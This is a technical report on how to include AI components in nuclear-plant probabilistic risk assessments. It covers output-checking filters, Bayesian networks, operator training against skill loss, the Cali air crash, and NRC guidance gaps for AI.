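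DARE accepted no wrong estimates in 510,000 attempts, but each test set contained only 255 separate events. By the 3/n rule, up to about 1.2 percent of similar events could still include a wrong estimate that DARE accepts. All the events also involved the same kind of pump failure in the same simulated reactor.

The result also depends on the settings. The team tuned DARE to accept no wrong estimates in the training data while rejecting as few right ones as possible, but it then accepted about 500 wrong estimates in the first test set. They therefore advise engineers to leave a margin and to base the settings on practical considerations as well as optimisation.

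DARE also detected the effects of a drifting sensor. The team made a coolant temperature reading rise by an extra 0.1°C per second during one event. DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong estimates, but also 376 of the 691 correct ones.

The researchers call the score an "instantaneous success rate", but it measures similarity and is not a tested probability of being right. Engineers can raise it without changing the model by choosing a setting at which K falls more slowly. For hotter fuel, DARE gave some correct estimates scores near zero. When the researchers put the score into a standard reliability equation, the resulting curve was erratic and fell with every use, although software does not wear out. A simpler formula, Q multiplied by the expected closeness to the training data, avoids both problems. The researchers acknowledge that this formula may be incomplete and still recommend checking each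 output in real time.

A PRA could make better use of the two error rates, the share of wrong outputs accepted and the share of right outputs rejected. When an output is rejected, the crew must manage as if the adviser were unavailable, with a 3 percent chance of failure in the invented example. Suppose a filter on the adviser caught every wrong diagnosis and rejected 11 percent of the right ones, as DARE did on the most familiar test set. The probability of crew failure would fall from 0.0109 to 0.0084. If the filter instead rejected 46 percent of the right ones, as on the colder set, the probability would rise to 0.0169. A filter that catches every wrong output can therefore still make crew failure more likely if the crew has lost the skill to manage without the AI.

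### Bayesian networks for people and automation

An event tree becomes unwieldy when one cause affects several branches. For example, a stuck flow sensor can make the AI wrong and mislead the operator who checks the AI. Analysts can represent this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. The analyst estimates how often the sensor sticks, say in 1 percent of accidents, and how often the AI and the crew each fail with a stuck sensor and with a working one. Software then combines these estimates.

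Analysts can also use a Bayesian network to work backwards from a failure to its likely causes. In the adviser example, the AI gives a wrong diagnosis in only 1.9 percent of accidents. But if the crew has failed, the probability that the AI was wrong is 0.0057/0.0109, or 52 percent. Designers can use this result to decide where to look first for an improvement.

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, built such a network for a vessel that separates gas from liquid at an industrial plant. In the model, an accident occurred only if the normal controls, the operator's response, the automatic safety system and a manual shutdown all failed. Wen combined ten causes of equipment and software failure with 15 influences on human error, such as noise, fatigue and training. The probability of an accident ranged from 7.6 to 110 in a million, depending on whether every input was at the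 low or high end of its range.

A simpler method, which treats the four layers as independent and multiplies their failure probabilities, gave 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1 in a million. The network's estimate was 76 to 1,100 times higher. Dependence between the layers probably explains some of the difference, but the two calculations also used different failure probabilities, so the comparison can't show how much.

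The study has little on learned components. Wen uses "AI" mostly for conventional control equipment and leaves machine-learning controllers for later work. The network contains an entry for "model uncertainty", with a probability between 2.7 and 5.6 percent. But three quite different problems, including a network communication failure and a lack of storage, have the same range, which suggests a rough estimate rather than a measurement. Wen says that some inputs were expert judgement and that such imprecise ranges are suitable only for comparing options.

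The Risk Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented another Bayesian network for dependence between human actions. It separates the effect of one action on the next from the effects of shared influences and changing plant conditions. Their example, operating valves in a nuclear plant, did not involve AI, but analysts could use the same structure for two operators who read the same wrong diagnosis.

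### AI-driven maintenance in a plant's PRA

*Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Illinois project that connects AI-driven maintenance to a PRA. Its case study is a simplified plant in which pipes connected to the pumps slowly crack from corrosion. One part of the model simulates the cracks. A second part uses machine learning to predict how fast the pipes will deteriorate and to recommend maintenance. A third estimates how often maintenance staff make mistakes and how long their work takes. The results feed into calculations of core damage and lost electricity production.

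Keeping the simulated crack separate from the AI's prediction lets analysts see what happens when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the AI predicts a 1 percent chance of a leak each year, but the simulated pipe has a 2 percent chance. If operators wait five years for the next inspection, they expect about a 5 percent chance of a leak over that time, when the simulated pipe's chance is nearly 10 percent. However, the developers trained and checked the AI against equations for how cracks grow, and the simulation also relies on such equations. An error shared by the AI and the simulation would not show up as a difference between them.

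Bui and colleagues also plan to account for how transparent the AI is and how much staff trust it, two influences that they say existing methods of human reliability analysis leave out. They are using a plant simulator connected to an AI model to measure how error rates change with both. Those measurements could help replace the invented 30 percent in the adviser example. As of July 2026, the team had designed the study but had no quantitative risk results.

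The same group's work on emergency diesel generators suggests what a finished analysis might look like. The researchers simulated cracks in an oil coupling over 40 years to estimate the share of generator failures that would disable both of a plant's generators. Their estimate for the coupling was 0.0023, compared with an industry figure of 0.0138 for generator failures in general. But the coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded failures, so the combined figure fell by 1.6 percent, to 0.0136.

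The other 51 failures kept the simulation from influencing the answer too much. For an AI component, analysts would have few or no recorded failures to combine with a simulation, so any mistake in the simulation would carry directly into the PRA.

### Estimating crew error in real time

PRA analysts normally estimate the probability of human error long before an accident. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating the estimate continuously while operators work, and using it to limit what an AI assistant may do. A neural network first identifies the event from plant readings. Other software finds the relevant procedure and traces the screens the operator must use. A simulated operator then carries out the steps to predict how long they will take, and a language model rates factors such as task difficulty.

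The system turns the predicted time into a probability that the crew will finish too late. Following NRC guidance, it models completion times in the control room with a lognormal distribution, using a standard deviation of 0.28 for the logarithm of the time. In the earlier takeover example, a crew with an alarm needed 16 minutes and had 20. If 16 minutes is the median, the probability of taking longer than 20 is about 21 percent. For the crew without an alarm, whose median is 22 minutes, the probability is about 63 percent.

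The system combines this probability with the probability of mistakes in understanding or deciding. If the combined probability exceeds a set limit, the assistant may only make suggestions, and an operator must approve them.

The evidence for NuHF-Claw is thin. The paper describes three graduate students who each spent 20 to 40 minutes on a simulated reactor shutdown, but mentions six participants elsewhere. It reports that predicted times closely matched recorded times and gives workload scores for three operator roles, but gives no value for the probability of human error. The framework also does not include a probability that its own AI components are wrong. If the neural network identifies the wrong event, the system could calculate a low risk for a procedure the crew should not be following.

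*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well operators understand the plant. Its predictions differed from operators' questionnaire scores by 13.8 percent on average. But operators can feel sure they understand the plant and still be mistaken, especially if a wrong AI diagnosis has convinced them. Before a PRA could use such scores, researchers would have to show how the scores relate to actual errors.

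### Numerical estimates or bounding assumptions

Leaving an AI component's failure out of the calculation in effect sets its probability to zero. Nobody can yet measure that probability reliably, so analysts can either estimate it or assume the worst case and check whether the plant is still safe enough.

The main argument for estimating the probability of AI failures is that plants have to compare options. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that an AI failure may be tolerable if the safety benefit demonstrably outweighs the risk, for example when AI replaces people who handle hazardous material in a glove box. An analyst can't show this by assuming that the AI always fails, because the benefit then disappears from the calculation. Very pessimistic assumptions can also distort the rest of a PRA. If an AI failure dominates the result only because of those assumptions, the plant may spend money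 on preventing it that would have prevented more accidents elsewhere.

An invented number can come to look reliable as people copy it. A figure of 2 percent that began as a guess in a workshop may appear in the PRA beside a pump failure rate based on thousands of records, and a later reader may not know which one was a guess. A bounding assumption avoids this problem and remains valid when the model drifts or the developers retrain it.

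But "treat the AI as failed" can mean several things, so the table uses different assumptions about the adviser. In the table, the crew's task is to start feed and bleed after the plant has lost both main and auxiliary feedwater. In the original worked example, this loss happens 60 times in a million years.

| Assumption | Crew failure probability | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser installed | 0.01 | 0.6 |
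| Central estimates from the event tree | 0.0109 | 0.7 |
| Right advice doesn't help, but wrong advice still harms | 0.0165 | 1.0 |
| Adviser always unavailable | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| Adviser always wrong when available | 0.29 | 17 |

Assuming that the adviser is always unavailable gives a result almost ten times lower than assuming it is always wrong. The first assumption is therefore not conservative, because it covers only failures that the crew can see. Even the last row is not a strict bound, because it assumes that crews reject wrong advice 70 percent of the time. If they never did, core damage would occur nearly 60 times in a million years.

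Analysts can also bound the dependence between repeated outputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines an emergency braking system with a learned detector that looks for a sign in a series of images. Its fault tree treats a miss in each image as a random failure, but the paper identifies a worst case in which the detector consistently gets the same input wrong. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 10 percent of images, and the system needs to see it in at least three of five. The system fails about 0.9 percent of the time if the misses are independent, but 10 percent of the time if the detector misses a given sign in either all five images or none. Without evidence about how the misses cluster, an analyst should use the higher figure.

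It makes sense to start with the bounding case, in which the AI gives the most harmful output it can. If the plant still meets its safety targets, the analyst doesn't need to know how often that happens. This will often be true when conventional equipment limits the AI's output, as with the feedwater controller. It is less likely for an AI adviser whose wrong diagnosis could take away the crew's last chance to prevent core damage.

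When a plant fails the bounding test, its engineers should first try to change the design, for instance by giving the crew an independent display. If they still need an estimate, they should give a range, because a single value would overstate what they know. The third row of the table is a cautious starting point. It includes the harm from wrong advice but leaves out the benefit of correct advice until simulator trials have demonstrated it. The analyst should record next to each number whether it came from plant records, tests or judgement, and which version of the model it describes. After each retraining, the analyst can use the bound again until the developers have tested the new version.

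## Training operators to return to manual operation

In the adviser example, which uses invented figures, crews who had come to rely on the AI failed three times as often without it as crews who had never had it. Training could narrow that gap. The measurements of skill loss most relevant to AI come from medicine and conflict rather than nuclear plants.

### Why better automation leaves less practice

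Suppose the learned feedwater controller fails once every two years and five crews share the shifts. Each crew would then have to take over about once every ten years on average, and more than a third of crews would go ten years without doing so. If the controller failed half as often, the average gap would grow to 20 years.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants long before those plants used neural networks. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Without practice, operators lose skill, especially in judging the size and timing of adjustments. An expert who has spent years monitoring an automated system may therefore control the plant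 like a beginner, and may not know whether a fault or their own corrections are making the water level swing. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and fewer distractions.

Operators' knowledge also fades. Those who run a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, and some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A crew that suddenly loses an AI component does not have time to do this.

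Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later operators would not have. A plant that installs AI could have the same problem, and it could take years to appear. The plant's first crews might handle failures well for ten years, but their record would be weak evidence of how well their replacements would do.

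### What studies of skill loss have measured

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using software that marks possible bowel growths on a screen, but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

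The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but it could have other explanations. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. A medical AI specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier.

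*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on this kind of skill loss only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since given a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

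Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a control room, where a crew loses the AI while still in the habit of using it and has minutes to adjust rather than a hundred examinations. The Norwegian result is less certain for newer doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

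The closest nuclear job to these doctors' work is probably using AI to mark suspicious places in ultrasonic scans of welds. Control room crews work as a team, diagnose faults from many instruments and adjust equipment, so the fall of six percentage points is not a suitable input for a PRA. But one possible cause of that fall could also affect operators. In an earlier experiment that both Zhou and Pedersen and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. An operator with an AI adviser might likewise look at fewer instruments.

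The nuclear simulator studies that Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined were too short to measure what crews forget over several years. *A Survey of Proposed Standards and Regulations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mena, Babicz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a number of aviation accidents have been attributed to lost skills. Researchers cannot calculate a rate of skill loss from accidents, because nobody knows how the same pilots would have flown with more practice.

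### American Airlines Flight 965

Pilots who know how to fly without a computer can also fail to use that skill. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official investigation by Colombia's aviation authority, describes such a failure on 20 December 1995. A Boeing 757 from Miami was approaching Cali at night, about two hours late.

The captain set the navigation computer to fly directly to Cali. This removed the points along the way from the display, including Tulua, the radio beacon where the approach began. The controller then offered a different runway, and the pilots accepted although they had little time to prepare. One of them entered "R", the chart's label for the Rozo beacon near the runway. The computer listed twelve beacons under that letter, and the pilot seems to have chosen the first, Romeo, near Bogotá, 132 miles away. Rozo was not on the list because the database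 held it only under its full name.

The aircraft turned left towards the mountains for about a minute and kept descending. The pilots asked each other where they were and went on searching the computer for Tulua, which they had already passed. When they turned back, a mountain stood between them and the runway. The ground warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended, and the crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

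Aeronautica Civil found that one probable cause was the crew's failure to return to basic radio navigation when the navigation computer became confusing and took up too much of their attention. The computer ran conventional software, but a plausible wrong output from an AI would create a similar problem. Pilots had learned in training that the computer either works or fails completely. Because the screens were on, it was reasonable for the captain to think he was using the computer wrongly and to keep trying.

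Mena and colleagues cite this accident but call it flight 695 and write that the automated system had failed. According to the official report, the computer was working and followed the course a pilot had selected, so practice with a failed computer would not have prepared the crew for this situation.

The airline had used a similar crash near Kathmandu in 1992 to warn its pilots, in a course that more than 95 percent of them attended. It had also begun telling them to switch the computer partly or fully off when it added to their confusion. The investigators concluded that such information and advice were not enough. They also observed that people who have lost track of their situation cannot be expected to realise it, which is a good reason to give control room crews a fixed signal for taking over.

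### Building a training programme

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that training may need to cover how to identify AI failures, how to intervene and how to restore the AI afterwards. They state these as principles and leave the details to the plants. For the feedwater controller, a programme could start with a task analysis, in which trainers list what the network does in each plant condition, what the crew would have to do instead, which controls and readings they would use, and how many minutes they would have. The analysis should also cover the tasks of people outside the control room, such as the engineers who install new versions of the network.

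The task analysis also shows what equipment the training needs. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, and pictures of a control panel are enough to teach some faults that appear in steady readings. Operators need a dynamic simulation to learn faults that develop over time, and a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

Next, crews learn to recognise a failure. For the feedwater network, they practise comparing steam flow with feedwater flow, including cases where the network correctly adds water while the level reading rises. Without these cases, they may learn to switch off a working controller whenever it behaves unexpectedly.

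Operators then practise taking over as soon as the difference between the two flows reaches a fixed limit, without first looking for the cause. One operator announces that the network is off and takes manual control of the valve, and another confirms it.

Crews practice manual control in stages. They first hold the water level at steady power, then during a planned power change, then during swell with cold feedwater, and finally with a second fault elsewhere in the plant. They also need to practice restoring the AI. The most useful exercise is one in which the crew should refuse to restore it because the feedwater is still colder than in any test of the AI, even though the level is steady and everyone would like to switch it back on.

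Trainers should assess crews at the start of a session, before any refresher, because a real failure will not come just after a lesson. The test should also include enough scenarios in which the AI is right that a crew cannot do well by always rejecting its advice. Such a crew would get a perfect score if the AI failed in all ten scenarios, but 40 percent if it failed in four. A single plant has too few crews to estimate their failure rate reliably. If all five crews at a plant pass a scenario once, their true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so plants with the same AI should pool their results.

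Each new version of the model may outdate some of this training. Before installing one, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored scenarios and give trainers a list of the cases where the two versions behave differently. For example, if the new version adds water earlier during swell, a crew that knows only the old version may mistake this for a fault. If one crew trains each week, five crews need five weeks to learn the change, so a plant that updated its model every month would always have some crew working with a version it had never practised on.

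### Four simulator scenarios

The scenarios use the feedwater network and the crew's diagnostic assistant. The numbers are illustrative, and a plant would set its own based on its safety analysis.

| Scenario | What the instructor does | What the crew sees | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen output | Holds the network's valve command constant while power rises from 80 to 90 percent | No alarm, a valve that does not move, and a slowly falling level | An operator sets the valve by hand before the level reaches the trip limit |
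| Slow drift | Starts the session a month after the plant fitted a new feedwater heater | A level 4 points below normal, and records that show the gap growing | The crew reports the trend and switches the network off before a planned power change |
| Plausible wrong diagnosis | Stops all feedwater and makes the assistant's flow sensor stick | A message that the pumps are recovering, and falling steam generator levels on a separate display | The crew starts feed and bleed within 30 minutes |
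| Loss of the AI during a transient | Stops one of two feedwater pumps and cuts power to the AI's computers | Blank AI screens, many alarms and a quickly falling level | One operator controls the level while the others reduce reactor power, and the reactor does not trip |

In the frozen-output scenario, the computer keeps sending a valid signal, so a watchdog timer does not react. A crew that trips the reactor by hand in time has acted safely but missed the purpose of the exercise, and the trainer should record the two results separately.

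Because real drift takes weeks and a simulator session lasts only hours, the scenario starts when the drift is nearly complete. To see how the drift developed, the crew has to read the records it would inherit from other shifts. This tests whether anyone looks at long-term trends, a habit crews have little reason to develop while the level stays within limits.

Trainers should pair the wrong-diagnosis scenario with a second version in which the assistant gives the same message but the pumps are recovering. In that version, starting feed and bleed would needlessly spill reactor coolant into the containment building. Crews should not know in advance which version they will get, so that they can pass both only by checking the separate display.

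Losing the AI during a transient is easy to notice but gives operators a lot of work at once. Trainers should run this scenario with the smallest crew the plant allows on a night shift.

### Why the simulator needs the AI's faults

A training simulator normally calculates how the core, pumps and pipes would behave. If its programmers represent the AI with a simple formula that always holds the level steady, crews learn in every session to trust the AI. It is better to connect the simulator to a copy of the plant's neural network, with the same weights, so that the AI makes some of its real mistakes when conditions become unusual.

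An AI tool running in the simulator will not make every error that crews need to practise handling, especially if its developers trained it on the same simulator. Instructors therefore also need controls that freeze the tool's output, shift it gradually or strengthen the simulated swell. A language model may word the same wrong answer differently each time, so instructors who want to compare crews should record one answer and replay it.

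A simulated sensor fault must affect everything that uses the sensor. If the flow reading sticks on the main display but the simulator still feeds the true value to the assistant, the crew will get a correct diagnosis that it would not get in the plant.

Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommends teaching general strategies and using rare events known to the trainer but not the trainees. For AI components, one such strategy is to find a reading that the AI has not processed and compare it with the AI's output. Crews can practise this on a different fault each time, so they learn the method and not just the answers to particular scenarios.

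### AI as a tool for instructors

Training crews to handle AI failures is different from using AI to run their training. In October 2026, Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear plant simulators, would build Nuclearn's AI into its products. Instructors will be able to use it to write scenarios in ordinary language, summarize a crew's performance, create quizzes that adapt to each trainee and explain the plant's physics. A crew could train with all of these tools without ever seeing an AI component fail.

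The tools might help instructors write more variations of the four scenarios, but someone must check the results, because the whole crew would learn the same mistake from an invented explanation of why a water level rises.

Nuclearn also plans to use simulator access and data to develop its own products, including decision-support tools for operators. If a tool and the crew are both trained on the same simulator, both may pick up its errors, and the crew would be less likely to notice when the tool is wrong.

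### How often crews should practise

Plants can set practice intervals by measuring how crews slow down. In the earlier takeover with an alarm, the crew needed 16 of the 20 minutes available, including 5 minutes to restore the level by hand. Suppose that tests at the start of training sessions gave these times for the manual step, and that the other steps still took 11 minutes:

| Months since last practice | Minutes to restore the level | Minutes to spare |
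|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 11 | −2 |

Annual practice would be too rare in this example. Practice every six months would leave an average crew one minute to spare and a slow crew none, so the plant should probably choose three months. Crews could practice much less often for a task that allows two hours. The plant should also time how long crews take to notice the failure and decide to act, because those steps may slow down at a different rate.

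Many US crews already train about one week in every five or six, so a session every three months could fit into the schedule. It would still take time from practice for pipe breaks and fires. If the four scenarios and their variations need three hours a quarter, trainers have to decide what to drop or how to combine the scenarios with existing training, for example by simulating an AI failure during an exercise that crews already do.

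### Manual operation in the plant

Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. This practice can reveal faults in the real plant that a simulator may not show. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as when the feedwater network opens a sticking valve a little wider each week. An operator who sets the valve by hand once a month will soon notice that it no longer responds as expected.

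Manual control can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The earlier figures can be used to compare the risks. The network starts to overfill the steam generator twice in ten years, and crews stop it half the time. Each overfilling they fail to stop adds 12 in a million to the chance of core damage. If practice raised their success rate from 50 to 60 percent, core damage frequency would fall by 0.24 per million years.

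If five crews each practise once a month, the plant holds 60 sessions a year. An ordinary turbine trip adds 1.2 in a million to the chance of core damage. If one session in 2,000 causes a trip, practice adds a core damage risk of about 0.04 per million years and is worthwhile. If one session in 100 causes a trip, the added risk is 0.72 per million years and the plant would be safer without the practice. The added risk equals the safety benefit of practice when one session in 300 causes a trip.

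Operators should therefore practise on the real valve only at steady power, with the protection system working and the network ready to resume control. They should practise handling swell and cold feedwater in the simulator. If simulator practice alone gives the same improvement, practice in the plant is harder to justify.

### Staffing and partial failures

A plant may want a smaller crew once AI has taken over some of the work, but the crew must still be large enough to cope if the AI fails. Suppose that after a feedwater pump stops, the usual procedures need 16 minutes of operators' attention in every 10 minutes, and the AI that controls the water level has failed, so controlling it by hand needs another 6. Two operators have only 20 minutes between them, which is less than the 22 needed, so the plant needs a third. If the diagnostic assistant fails as well and adds another 5 minutes of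 work, the total is 27 of the three operators' 30 minutes, which leaves them almost no time to check each other.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise plants to consider setting minimum qualifications for staff whose work AI assists, and having enough staff to back each other up. Calling in a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has also practised manual control, because one who has not controlled the water level by hand for five years brings the crew extra attention but little skill.

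Often only part of an AI component fails. If the network loses its feedwater temperature reading, it may still hold the level at steady power but respond badly when power changes. Bainbridge argues that automation should fail obviously, because operators have trouble noticing when it gets worse gradually. Designers can do this by giving the network a few clear modes, such as full use, steady power only and off. If the temperature reading were lost, the network would switch to steady power only and operators would see a message saying so.

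Six inputs, each working or not, give 64 combinations, and no crew could learn the right response to each, but three modes are few enough to practise. In steady-power mode, the crew learns to postpone a planned power change or take manual control of the valve before the change begins. If the change is unplanned, they take control at once.

### Can training make people good monitors?

People are poor at watching for rare events, and training does little to change this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on something for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Having operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She adds that operators cannot check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them.

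Regular checks only partly solve the problem. In the takeover without an alarm, the crew had to notice the failure within 10 minutes of its start. If an operator compares steam flow with feedwater flow every half hour and the failure begins at a random moment, the chance of a check within those 10 minutes is only one in three. Checking every 10 minutes would catch the failure in time, provided the difference was already visible, but it would mean 72 checks in a 12-hour shift, and after a few weeks without a failure the operator might no longer be paying attention to them.

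A conventional alarm can compare the two flows every second, without the lapses in attention that affect operators. The plant should install one, and the crew should test it at the start of each shift, because silence could mean that the alarm has failed. Training can then concentrate on responding to the alarm, which crews can practise and trainers can measure. Analysts should give operators little credit in a PRA for noticing a silent failure without an alarm, however well trained they are.

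## What nuclear regulators ask for and where guidance is missing

US nuclear plants have little official guidance on what crew training for AI failures should contain. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas identified this gap and seven others in a study for the NRC, which began the work in June 2023 and published the result in October 2024.

SwRI worked mainly from the NRC's regulatory guides, each of which describes a method the NRC will accept for meeting its regulations. Plants must meet the regulations by law, but they may propose a different method. The guides are usually more detailed than the regulations, so they are more likely to contain wording that doesn't fit AI.

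### The gap assessment

SwRI asked three questions about each guide, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Could a plant use AI for anything the guide covers? Is the guide flexible enough to allow it? Does it give a reviewer enough to evaluate the AI? SwRI then checked the regulations for conflicts. The NRC says the study covered more than 500 guides. SwRI found potential gaps in 71 of them, or about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories:

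| Category | Problem with the guides |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | They assume that a person does a task that AI could do |
| Special computations | They say too little about how to evaluate calculations made with AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | Their lists of systems to test may leave out AI |
| Control room habitability | They protect the people inside, but an autonomous plant might need to protect only equipment |
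| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | They assume that people carry out the routine checks |
| Software for safety-related uses | They suit software in general but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | They reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | They leave open what crews should learn once AI does part of the work |

Implied manual actions are also the main source of possible conflict with the regulations. Suppose a guide calls for a technician to compare two water level sensors every shift, and the plant assigns the comparison to an AI component. The plant could argue that the comparison still happens, but an inspector could reply that a person is supposed to do it. Most regulations avoid this dispute because they require an action without saying who must perform it.

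Deleting the word "technician" from the guide would settle the legal question but could weaken safety. A technician who walks to the sensors may also hear a noisy pump or see a leak, and no guide lists those checks because nobody expected a machine to do the job. Before the NRC rewrites such a guide, its staff should work out what else the technician contributes. The same issue arises in periodic testing, the category with the most guides.

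The guides on initial testing list specific systems to test before a plant starts running, and an AI component may not be among them. SwRI expects plants to test AI in safety systems fully, including how it behaves when the software malfunctions, and to test all AI for cybersecurity. But a start-up test covers only the version of the model installed at the time. If the developers retrain the feedwater network two years later, the plant has in effect installed a new component, so the guides on initial and periodic testing need to be consistent about which tests the plant must repeat.

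SwRI asked whether training programmes should cover only the controls that people operate, and whether AI systems should have switches for handing control to operators, but it answered neither question. The evidence on lost practice suggests that training should also cover the controls that AI normally operates. If the network sets the feedwater valve every day, people no longer normally operate that valve, so a programme limited to human-operated controls would drop the practice that crews need when the network fails. A handover switch is necessary wherever the PRA assumes that operators can take over.

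SwRI also said a fail-safe design should recognise inputs very different from the training data, recognise abnormal outputs, and stop errors from spreading. These functions resemble the supporting safety functions proposed for the feedwater network. However, none of the eight categories is devoted to estimating how often an AI component fails, which is what PRA analysts most need. The count of 71 reflects how often the wording of the guides fits AI badly, but is little help in identifying which misfits could contribute to an accident.

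### Guidance before new regulations

In September 2025, an NRC working group compared nine ways to close the gaps (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). It preferred five: a technical report, a research information letter, interim guidance for NRC staff, a desk guide, and one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. The less preferred options were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on standards agreed by industry, changing nothing, and writing new regulations, which came last on the list. The group based its view on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology.

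Only new regulations would bind plants. A desk guide could help an inspector ask better questions, but an applicant might not learn from it what evidence to submit. The group's dislike of "changing nothing" shows that the NRC's own specialists did not think the existing documents were enough.

SwRI had recommended general guides on data quality, testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and the checking of AI calculations. The working group instead recommended choosing the form of guidance separately for each subject area, starting with specific uses such as online monitoring. That should produce usable guidance sooner, but the rules could be inconsistent. Retraining raises the same problem for a valve controller, a bearing monitor and a diagnostic assistant, and separate teams could set different rules for retesting each one.

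Dennis acknowledges that the lack of guidance makes it hard for applicants and evaluators to judge whether a submission is complete. In the meantime, he recommends early meetings and shared drafts.

### What the NRC has done since

Argonne and Sandia national laboratories have worked with the NRC on a mock application to find out what a complete submission might look like. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which the team both prepares and evaluates an application for a safety-related use of machine learning. According to the agendas in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the example is a model that monitors the condition of equipment, and the team presented a draft report in March 2026. The NRC plans to turn the work into a research information letter with options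 for evaluating several uses.

Condition monitoring is a sensible place to start because plants already want it and engineers usually have time to check the output. Reviewers will learn less from it about an AI adviser that a crew consults during an accident.

The NRC has also explored how closely to examine each monitoring system. In February 2026, it described a method that bases the level of scrutiny on how much the monitored equipment matters to risk, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts, what a failure could cause, and how proven the technology is. In May 2026, NRC staff were still developing a possible framework for evaluating machine learning used for monitoring.

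The turbine maintenance tool would be a good test of such a method. A turbine is not safety equipment, so its low rank would suggest light scrutiny. Reviewers would discover the tool's effect on core damage only if they traced the consequences of a failure beyond the turbine.

In September 2026, NRC officials announced that a "reformulated" AI strategy would follow within months. In FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, they mostly described AI for the agency's own office work, such as helping inspectors spend less time on administration. On AI in plants, Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, said the NRC needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail". She also said the agency was evaluating where its regulatory approaches may need to change.

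Some NRC web pages now use "SI", for "super intelligence", where they used to say "AI". One says the current framework is "generally sufficient to accommodate SI", and an older NRC copy has the same sentence with "AI". Both versions refer to SwRI's 2024 gap assessment. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the new wording could give the false impression that SwRI assessed such systems.

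### Human-factors reviews of newer reactors

In March 2026, the NRC finished *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (DRO-ISG-2023-03), separate guidance that helps staff review how people will operate new reactors. The guidance was not written for AI but still affects it. It applies mainly to applications under Part 53, a set of licensing rules meant to suit any reactor technology, though staff may also use it for some smaller reactors under the older rules.

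The NRC had designed its previous review guide, NUREG-0711, for large water-cooled reactors with conventional control rooms. Some of the newer designs may run autonomously, have only a simple control panel, or need no licensed operators. An October 2024 draft of the new guidance from the NRC sets out five steps for deciding how much to review, and the final version keeps them:

1. Describe the plant and how people and automation will run it.
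2. Pick out the features that may need a human-factors review.
3. Choose which of the applicant's design activities to examine.
4. Select the standards to apply.
5. Assemble these choices into a review plan.

The final document has no heading on AI, so reviewers would presumably treat a learned controller as another kind of automation. Several of its requirements would still be useful. Applicants for an operating licence must analyse which functions belong to people and which to machines. They must also display the plant's safety parameters and directly indicate whether safety equipment can do its job. A reading that an AI component had filtered or summarised would arguably not be direct. The final list also includes a requirement, missing from the draft's list, about the means for licensed operators to start a reactor shutdown.

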